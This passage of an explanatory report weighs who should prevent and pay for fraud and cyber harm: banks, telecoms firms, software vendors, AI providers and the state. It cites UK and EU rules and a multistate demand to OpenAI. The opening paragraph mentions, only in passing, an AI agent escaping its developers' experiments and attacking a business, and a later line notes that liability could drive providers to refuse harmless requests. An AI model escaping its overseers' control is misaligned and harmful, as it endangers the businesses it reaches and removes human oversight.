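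The complaint also argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is a fair rule for who should pay for the damage, but it is less useful for deciding who should act, because the wholesaler has to patch its website against criminals anyway, and the same patch might keep out an escaped agent.

### Weighing the candidates

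A good owner can see the threat, change something that matters and lose something if it does nothing. Each of the six main candidates has at least one weakness:

| Candidate | What it can see | What it can change | What it loses now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target organisation | Its own payments and systems | Call-backs, logins, patching | Often the whole loss |
| Bank | Payments across many customers, and the receiving account | Name checks, holds, account closures | Half of eligible refunds in the UK, usually less elsewhere |
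| Telecoms company | Numbers and calling patterns | Blocking false numbers and suspicious texts | Little, except where a law makes it pay |
| Software vendor | Its code and reported flaws | The fix itself, for every customer | Mainly reputation and sales |
| AI provider | Its own agents, and customers' use of hosted models | Test environments, safeguards, accounts | Reputation, and possibly damages or penalties |
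| State | Crime reports and, with legal powers, company records | Duties, penalties, prosecutions | Public trust, but seldom money |

The target should own its internal controls, because nobody else can make its bookkeeper call a supplier to check a payment. This is a weaker reason to make it bear the whole loss, because the receiving bank can see warning signs that the wholesaler can't, such as an account opened last week that has just received payments from six strangers. For payment fraud, the best arrangement is probably Britain's system of splitting losses between banks, extended to cover mid-sized firms that can show they made the call. The British results support splitting losses between banks, but no scheme described here has tested extending it to those firms.

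Telecoms companies and online platforms have the weakest incentives to prevent fraud relative to their influence over it. UK Finance found that 17% of APP fraud cases in 2025 began with a call or text, and these made up 28% of losses. Another 66% began online and made up 32% of losses. These figures are rough because they rely on what victims told their banks. Business Quarter reports that UK Finance wants stronger duties on both industries. The case for them is good because a bank sees the fraud only at the last step, though banks also have an obvious interest in sharing the bill. Specific duties like Singapore's may suit these companies better than shared refunds, which would be hard to apportion when a call, a social media profile and an email all played a part.

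For software flaws, the vendor is usually the least-cost avoider until it releases a patch, since one fix serves every customer. After that, the customer is the least-cost avoider. Software licences usually limit what a vendor owes when a flaw causes damage, so vendors have less reason to look for flaws than their customers would like. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require vendors to handle flaws and supply security updates, with most duties starting in December 2027. New EU product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, also cover software, but they compensate people, not companies.

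AI providers should be responsible for what their own agents do, including in tests. They can also reasonably have a duty to monitor for misuse by customers, act on it quickly and warn victims. Making them fully liable for every fraud would go too far, because monitoring catches only part of the abuse and full liability could push them to refuse harmless requests or read far more private conversations.

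The state is poorly placed to own a particular firm's risk, because it can't know details such as which supplier changed banks last week. But only the state can give the other five a reason to act and make them reveal what they know. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 15 US states have jointly demanded answers from OpenAI about the July break-in. In Britain, the PSR (2026) planned to publish data in December 2026 on which platforms and services fraudsters use most, and to consult on changes to the refund rule, with a decision due in May 2027. Its listed consultation topics include investment scams and the standard of care, but not refunds for larger companies.
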